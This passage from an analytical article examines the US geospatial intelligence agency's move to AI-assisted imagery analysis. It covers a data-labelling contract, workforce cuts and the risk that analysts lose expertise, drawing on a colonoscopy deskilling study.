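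NGA chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup founded in 2020, for the data labeling contract. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the three-year contract was awarded in September 2025, with an option for four more years. The company's partners include the US arm of BAE Systems and Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. NGA had already hired Maxar to supply detections, so the same supplier is now helping to label the data that trains NGA's own detectors. Scale AI, which had worked on the programme for four years, was among the larger rivals that lost, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*.

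Most of the people who draw the boxes are not veteran imagery analysts. Peter Kant, the company's founder, got the idea from an Israeli military unit that trains autistic service members to label data. He told Observer that 60 percent of his staff were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and some other conditions. Many come through Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities. Applicants try the work in a one-week boot camp, and the company often offers graduates a paid internship. Melwood reports more than 130 graduates so far.

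Fairfax County Economic Development Authority's *How Enabled Intelligence and Melwood Are Redefining Talent Strategy* (2026) put the workforce at 110 people in April 2026, and the county reported 150 that October. Observer had reported more than 130 in late 2025, so the counts probably include different groups. Even with 150 people, $101 million a year would be about $670,000 per person. Either the partners and labelling software will do much of the work, or NGA doesn't expect to spend close to the ceiling.

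Kant says nothing leaves the company unless it is at least 95 percent accurate, compared with 60 to 70 percent for the industry. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a check of those figures. There is some evidence that beginners can learn to label well. Slides from a labelling vendor, in a presentation held by Sandia National Laboratories, describe a 2021 pilot for the Department of Homeland Security. After two months of training, fifteen autistic annotators performed about as well as four experts from the Transportation Security Administration. Four experts are too few for a precise comparison, and the vendor had a service to sell, but the result makes it plausible that a newcomer can learn a narrow recognition task in months. It is little evidence that newcomers could identify a launcher nobody has labelled before, and NGA would still need its own specialists for that.

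A 5 percent error rate in the labels may be acceptable for training data, since models cope fairly well with scattered mistakes, but it is a bigger problem for test data. A perfect model would score only about 95 percent against such labels, so NGA needs more expert people to prepare the test images if it is to show that a model has reached 99 percent.

### A smaller workforce with more AI training

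NGA offered its staff deferred resignation in February 2025, according to Defense One's *Largest US intelligence agencies press employees to resign* (2025). Under the government-wide version, employees who agreed to leave kept their pay for several months. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an unnamed person who expected civilian cuts at every combat support agency, including NGA. At a conference that spring, Whitworth said of his staff, "They're humans, they have stresses," according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA’s Frank Whitworth on Workforce Reduction, AI Deployment* (2025).

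NGA has not published how many people left. In June 2026 its website listed about 14,500 civilian, military and contract employees, according to Defense One. Whitworth had put the total at about 16,000 before the cuts. The difference is about 9 percent, but the two totals may not count the same people. The number of imagery analysts among those who left is also unknown. Resignation offers tend to attract people who are close to retirement or can easily find other work, so the agency may have lost a disproportionate share of its experts.

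Fewer beginners were joining the agency too. The inspector general's *NGA OIG Fall FY25 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that NGA had quickly carried out the president's January 2025 hiring freeze. The inspector general also listed AI and workforce adjustments among NGA's top challenges in November 2025, after a year in which the agency had reorganised.

NGA was hiring again by June 2026, with different requirements. Baker said that every new employee had to prove some ability in AI and data management, and that all staff had to take training in both. Bredenkamp told Congress that the agency was "hiring and upskilling professionals capable of delivering AI-enabled GEOINT production". Sasha Muth, Harless's deputy, said NGA would spend much of 2026 deciding when and how analysts use AI and reassessing the qualifications for entry-level jobs, according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency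 officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top*. She acknowledged "a lot of fear" among employees that their jobs would disappear. In these accounts, officials discuss learning to use the software but don't mention practice at reading images without it.

### What the 40 percent figure measures

The best-known figure in favour of automation comes from Whitworth, who said analysts had sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year. The public part of the Defense Daily article doesn't give the starting volume, hours worked or error rate. "Sorted through" could mean that analysts read an image carefully or that they quickly decided it held nothing of interest.

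If analysts worked the same hours as before, a 40 percent increase in images would cut the average time per image by about 29 percent, for example from five minutes to a little over three and a half. That could be harmless if the software mostly helped analysts dismiss images of empty desert, but it would be worrying if they spent less time on important images.

The figure is also weak evidence that analysts have been freed for harder problems, because time they spend on more images is not available for deeper work. If NGA had kept the volume of imagery constant, the same gain in speed would have freed more than 11 hours of a 40-hour week. A 40 percent rise in volume suggests that analysts used much of the time saved to read more images. The agency expects its data to more than triple by 2032, so managers will be tempted to use future savings in the same way.

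### How an agency could run out of experts

New analysts learn largely by doing routine work, such as counting aircraft at quiet airfields while a senior colleague corrects their mistakes. After enough of these images, they know what normal looks like. If software does the counting, beginners see mainly the images it flags as strange without having learned what normal ones look like, and fewer of them become experts. As the current experts retire, eventually nobody is left who can tell the engineers about new errors in the model, such as labeling drilling trucks as missile launchers.

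John Wilson of the University of Southern California raised the same problem at a May 2026 panel moderated by a member of NGA's college. He asked how anyone would reach a senior post if AI adds senior posts but removes junior ones. According to SpaceWatch.Global, the other university panellists answered that basic education would become more important. A degree can teach optics and geography, but not the experience an analyst gains from watching one airfield for ten years.

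Muth has expressed a similar fear about NGA. According to DefenseScoop, she was most afraid that the agency would "lose a lot of expertise" within five years because it had automated so much of the work that teaches people their trade. She was speaking on a panel about personnel work and mentioned human resources specifically, so her remark is not evidence that imagery analysts are losing skills.

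The damage would also be slow to appear. Suppose an office has 100 experts, each of whom works for 20 years after ten years of training, so that five retire every year. Half of all beginners leave before they become experts, so the office takes in ten a year. It then cuts its intake to four. For ten years the number of experts stays the same, because people already in training replace those who retire. After that, only two new experts arrive each year. The office has 70 experts 20 years after the cut and 40 after 30 years. When managers notice the decline, they will need another ten years to train replacements.

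The claim that automating routine counts will leave fewer experts is the weaker part of the argument. Counting the same railcars for the thousandth time teaches very little. Beginners could also practise on old images with known answers, such as NGA's labelled images, and learn at once whether they were right, which analysts on a live shift often never find out. The claim that fewer experts will lead to worse models is stronger, at least for new equipment. Labellers can mark familiar aircraft from a reference sheet, but when an adversary fields a launcher that nobody has seen before, an expert has to write the sheet.

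### Evidence from endoscopists

No public study appears to have measured imagery analysts' skill before and after they began working with detectors. The closest evidence comes from doctors who guide a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can point out suspicious spots on the screen as they appear. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

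In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on whether routine AI use erodes doctors' skills. They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The later examinations took place several months after AI became routine, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. If the six-point drop is accurate, doctors working without the software missed growths in about 60 more patients per thousand after the change.

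The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients aged 60 or over, for example, had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31 percent lower odds of detection once AI was introduced, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Scimex, which published the media release, notes that the researchers stressed these limits and called for more research. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the results surprised him, and he suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, though the study did not test this.

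Searching a screen for something small and easily overlooked is close to what an imagery analyst does. But the doctors were already experts, so the study is about skilled people getting worse and cannot show whether beginners fail to learn. Analysts also work mostly with still images they can reopen, whereas a doctor has limited time with a moving picture. The doctors kept examining patients throughout, though, and analysts whose routine images go straight from the detector to the reader would get less practice than that.

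Trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas while the software is running. If it raised their detection rate by six points when it was on, and they lost six points when it was off, they would still find more adenomas overall by using it in more than half of their examinations. The average matters less for NGA because its models are most likely to fail together in the first days of a war, when an adversary brings out decoys and previously hidden equipment. Analysts would then have to work without reliable software when their mistakes were most dangerous.

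In Just Security, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense argues that regular use of generative AI could also erode the ability of national security staff to think critically and respond quickly. An imagery analyst could get worse at explaining why the trucks came to a base if a chatbot writes the explanation, since writing it is often how an analyst discovers that the evidence doesn't support it.

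### Whether freed analysts do better work

The case for automation is strongest for work that teaches analysts nothing, such as the hours of slide-making that Chris Parrett of the Rapid Capabilities Office complained about. Automating that work carries almost no risk of deskilling, and analysts could use the time to study one missile force closely, compare radar with ordinary images, or question a colleague's conclusion.

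NGA could never have employed enough people to establish a baseline for every site on Earth. A detector that counts trucks at thousands of places every week gives analysts a history that no human team could have compiled. When those counts show that a depot has emptied for the first time in four years, an analyst can work out why, which is a better use of the morning than counting trucks. This only works if the counts are accurate enough to tell a real change from cloud hiding the trucks.

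Most of the evidence comes from officials. Whitworth told Defense One that he saw more analysts meeting with the Maven and AI teams to describe the problems they wanted solved. That is a good sign, because analysts who help design the tools are more likely to understand how those tools fail. But this is the agency head's impression, and NGA doesn't appear to have published the hours its analysts spend on warning or the number of threats they found because software had taken over their routine work.

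NGA could test fairly cheaply whether its analysts are keeping their skills. Each year, it could give a few hundred analysts images with known contents and no machine-drawn boxes, then compare the number of objects found by those who joined before automation and those who joined after. If the newer analysts did worse, the agency could give them more unaided practice. The Federal Aviation Administration took a similar step in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often out of concern that constant use of the autopilot was weakening their skills.
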